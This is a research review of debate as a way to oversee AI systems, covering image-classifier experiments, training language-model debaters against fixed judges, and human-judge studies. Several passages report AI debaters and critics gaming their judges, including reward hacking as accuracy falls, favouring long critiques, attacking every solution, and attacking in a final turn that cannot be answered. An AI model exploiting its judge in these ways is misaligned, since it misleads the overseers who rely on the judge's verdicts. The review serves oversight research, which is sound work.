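In a second set of experiments, the researchers trained the judge while the agents played against it. At each step, the agents searched for their best play against the current judge. The judge saw the result, and training moved its prediction towards the true class, so the judge could learn which tricks the agents used.

When the judge could see which class the first agent had named, debate gave no meaningful advantage over consultancy. On digits, consultancy reached 94.4 percent and the best debate 94.1. On whitened clothing, consultancy reached 75.5 percent and the best debate 76.2. On photographs, a two-turn debate beat consultancy by about one point, a difference the researchers estimate is not statistically significant. Four-turn debates did worse than two-turn debates almost everywhere, and the researchers have no clear explanation.

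The trained judges mostly learned to accept the first agent's claim, while penalizing lies that the visible cells contradicted. This was enough to make honesty the agent's best choice in most cases. Telling the judge which agent had revealed each cell made little difference, except when the judge couldn't see the named class. In a two-turn debate on digits without the named class, the judge was right 92.3 percent of the time if it was told who had revealed each cell and 87 percent if it wasn't.

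Training the judge is similar to half of Nesov's suggestion, because it corrects the proxy where optimization has exposed a fault. It seems to help about as much as adding an opponent. On whitened clothing, consultancy with a trained judge reached 75.5 percent, and debate with an untrained judge reached 75.4 percent at its best limit. The comparison is rough, since the trained judge also saw the named class and its agents searched only 1,296 sets of cells per image. The training also required the true class of every image, which Nesov's reviewers would not have, and it left the base distribution unchanged.

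The game produced empty debates when the second agent also named a class and each agent tried to make the judge more confident in its own class than in the other's. If both named the same class, neither could gain anything, so they had no reason to show informative cells. Judges who couldn't see the named classes were then right only about 58 percent of the time on digits, slightly worse than with random cells. Kosoy worried that two copies of a model might cooperate to make empty speeches, but these debates were empty without any cooperation. The researchers suggest letting the second agent name its class only after all the cells are visible.

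### Random cells and random sentences

The main caveat is that the quantilizers use a uniform base distribution, in which every choice of cells is equally likely. This works for these images because random cells are often informative and seldom misleading. The researchers point out that random lines from a book would rarely help answer a specific question about it. Random strings of characters, as in Kosoy's uniform distribution, would help even less. The finding that choosing cells without optimization works nearly as well as the best debate is therefore weak evidence about debates in words, where debaters first have to find a useful argument.

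The quantilizers also have unrealistic foresight, because each one ranks its moves by calculating exactly how the later quantilizers are likely to play. The limit makes its choices more random, but it still understands the game perfectly, whereas a human debater sometimes misses a good reply. The researchers think this makes longer debates less humanlike. They also didn't apply the limit to the choice of class, because with a uniform base distribution the agent would then name random classes.

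The experiment does not test for Lovecraftian utterances, because the agents present cells rather than arguments, and the judge is a small image classifier that can't be persuaded to stop reasoning. The researchers did let the agents send one extra bit with each cell, as a minimal language that the judge could learn to interpret. The agents mostly used the bits to repeat the class they had already named, and accuracy hardly changed.

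### Training debaters in 2024

Experiments with language models test real arguments, though usually with less control over optimization. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave the first evidence that training models to win debates can help a judge. Two copies of a small Llama model argued for different answers to a question about a short story. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted.

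Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of the same model from 31 to 67 percent, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training also made consultants more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate when judging them. Trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, while trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

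The researchers also tested the models on a second judge that had not been used in training. The debaters that did best with the first judge also did best with the second, with a correlation of 0.98 between their win rates. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

Arnesen and colleagues then tested what the opponent contributed. They gave the judge speeches by two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. The judge was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for debate and 68 percent for a single consultant. Debates with one speech per side, which left no room for a reply, worked as well as debates with two. Most of the benefit therefore came from hearing both sides, and very little from refutation. This is a problem for the theory of debate, which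 relies on refutation.

These results concern the judge, and Michael, who co-wrote the study, said in his talk the same year that the field still had to show that debate could train the models themselves to be more accurate. He also noted that a group at DeepMind had found no benefit from debate on several tasks where the debaters had no hidden text to quote.

### Selecting the best of many debates

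In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied this question without training any models, using best-of-N sampling, which has the same upper limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. A proposer writes a solution, a critic may attack it, the proposer may answer, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This let them calculate what would happen if either side picked the best of any smaller number of attempts. The tasks were programming problems, formal proofs and visual puzzles. Because each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500, the main experiment had only 28 questions.

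Without a critic, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best made the programming answers less accurate, although the proposer won more often. In some settings, accuracy fell with as few as ten samples (q = 0.1). A weak judge can thus fail under very mild optimization, long before rare and exotic utterances become a concern. On the visual puzzles, accuracy instead rose by about 20 percentage points.

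Adding a critic reversed the decline on the programming problems and also helped on the formal proofs. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. On programming and puzzles, debate helped more than giving the proposer the same amount of extra text to reason in, but on proofs the extra reasoning helped more.

Optimizing the critic by taking the best of ten critiques made almost no difference compared with using an ordinary prompted critic. This can happen because the proposer's accuracy depends only on how the judge ranks the solutions. Suppose the judge at first gives a wrong solution a 90 percent chance of being right and a correct one 80 percent. An ordinary critic lowers these to 40 and 70 percent, so the judge now ranks the correct solution higher. A stronger critic might lower them to 20 and 60 percent, but the ranking would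 stay the same.

The result supports the claim that an opponent helps, but it doesn't support the idea that both sides need to get stronger together. Arcadia Alignment doesn't regard the matter as settled, since sampling noise would have hidden small gains from a better critic. The questions may also have been too easy, or the proposer too weakly optimized, for a stronger critic to matter. Best-of-N sampling can't show whether a model would learn a trick on one question and use it on the next, as it might in training.

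### Reinforcement learning against a fixed judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train the debaters, and made the accuracy measurements that Michael had said were missing. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and Bob, her critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67 percent of the problems itself and didn't change during training. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

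When Alice trained against the judge alone, her accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, even as her reward kept rising. The judge also became worse at telling her right answers from her wrong ones. With Bob as critic, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for much longer, and the judge stayed about as reliable as before. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training against the judge alone and training on the right answers.

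The stability probably matters more than the small gain of two percentage points, because developers who don't have the right answers can't tell when accuracy peaks and training should stop. The result is the best evidence so far that a judge's verdicts can stay reliable under optimization during real training. When the researchers used an even weaker judge, Alice learned to exploit it faster, but letting her reply to Bob's criticism made up for this.

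The balance between the players was fragile. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long ones. The researchers solved this by penalizing critiques above a fixed length, and limits of up to 150 words worked. However, some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Like the persuasion experiments, these results suggest that in AQD, a limit on q might have to come with limits on the form of an argument.

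Kenton and colleagues cite a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which training with a critic also made the solutions more accurate but the judge less reliable. In a preliminary run of that project, the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, whether or not it was correct. When it had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge began rejecting many more correct solutions.

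The solutions could still improve because a critic who attacks everything equally doesn't change which solutions do best. If the critic halves every solution's chance of winning, correct solutions might drop from 80 to 40 percent and wrong ones from 60 to 30, so training still favours the correct ones. But a judge this unreliable would be useless for AQD. If the debater who argues against loosening the limit can always win by sounding alarmed, the series will stop at its first step, whatever the real danger, and if the debater in favour is better at tricking the judge, it won't stop at all.

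Training two players together also remained difficult. Kenton and colleagues reduced the size of each training step to a quarter to keep the game stable. Small experiments with tic-tac-toe suggest another remedy, which is to train against older versions of the opponent as well. Players who trained only against the current version were the least stable. The best results came from picking four versions from the opponent's history at random and training against whichever did best. However, storing many old versions of a large language model takes a lot of storage space.

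### A critic who may agree

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when debate makes a weak judge better at rating answers in programming, logic and mathematics, without training the models. A strong model proposes a solution, and a critic of equal strength decides whether to agree with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. According to the instructions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a preprint about the same study, the two strong models are told that both can win if the solution is correct and the critic agrees.

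Compared with consultancy, debate clearly improved the judge's accuracy in five of the eight combinations of models and tasks, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. It had no clear effect in the other three. The improvement came mainly from the judge rejecting wrong solutions, because a critic could point to a contradiction in a puzzle or an input that made a program fail.

Elasky and colleagues found that this requires a critic that is better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and a judge capable enough to check what the critic says. The weakest judges summarized the arguments instead of checking them, and made mistakes in simple arithmetic when they did check.

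Even the better judges seemed to rely heavily on the critic. Recall, the share of cases of a given kind that a judge recognizes, was 0.875 for a medium-sized Qwen judge when the critic was right but only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop may reflect harder questions, since critics make more mistakes on those. But if a judge mostly repeats the critic's opinion, its accuracy depends on the critic's honesty and skill, and an optimized critic could exploit that reliance.

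Further exchanges after the critic's first statement added little or nothing. With the Gemini models on logic puzzles, for example, the judge's macro-F1, which averages how well it recognizes right solutions and how well it recognizes wrong ones, was 0.906 with the whole debate and 0.896 with only the solution and the critic's opening. The length of consultancy mattered more. With the gpt-oss models on mathematics, the judge scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with a consultant who kept defending the solution, and 0.750 with a consultant who gave the solution and said nothing more. Debate's advantage over the longer consultancy here came from avoiding the harm that one-sided persuasion does.

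One of two objections Julian Michael raised in a comment on the study was that macro-F1 might favour debate, because it gives higher scores to judges who say "right" and "wrong" about equally often. If 60.8 percent of solutions are right, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8 percent but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The researchers replied with a measure that gives zero to any judge who guesses, however often it says "right", and debate still did better in the same five cases.

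He also objected that this is not really debate, since no one has to oppose anyone else. The researchers accepted the description and said they wanted to test both kinds of game under training. The study supports the claim that a second opinion can strengthen a judge, but it doesn't test whether this works when the critic is rewarded for winning.

### Human judges with wrong beliefs

Most of these judges are AI models, while Kosoy and Nesov both have human judges in mind. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half of the judges started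 with a false general belief about the subject.

People chose the correct statement 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. Talking to a single consultant made no real difference to accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. A debate can therefore help people correct a mistaken belief, even when the debaters have not been trained to persuade them, as in this experiment.

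A judge who is right 57.6 percent of the time is still far too unreliable for calibration. In the running example, AQD reached a dangerous limit after three mistaken rulings in a row. If 42.4 percent of rulings were mistaken and the mistakes were independent, this would happen in about one of every 13 sets of three rulings. Judges in AQD would presumably be experts with more time, but their questions would also be much harder.

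It matters for Nesov's proposal whether a judge who learns something from one debate judges related questions better. Carro and colleagues tested this by showing people a debate on one question and then asking them another question on the same subject. For instance, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant, so this is at most weak evidence that the benefit spreads to related questions.

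Debate helped weaker AI judges less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop could be due to chance. It is therefore risky to replace human judges with a model and assume that debate will help the model in the same way.

Irving and colleagues had suggested using several judges and taking a majority vote. In these experiments, a weighted vote worked best for human judges, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. No method of combining AI judges' opinions improved accuracy significantly, even with larger panels. Discussion among similar judges could even reduce accuracy, because a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one.
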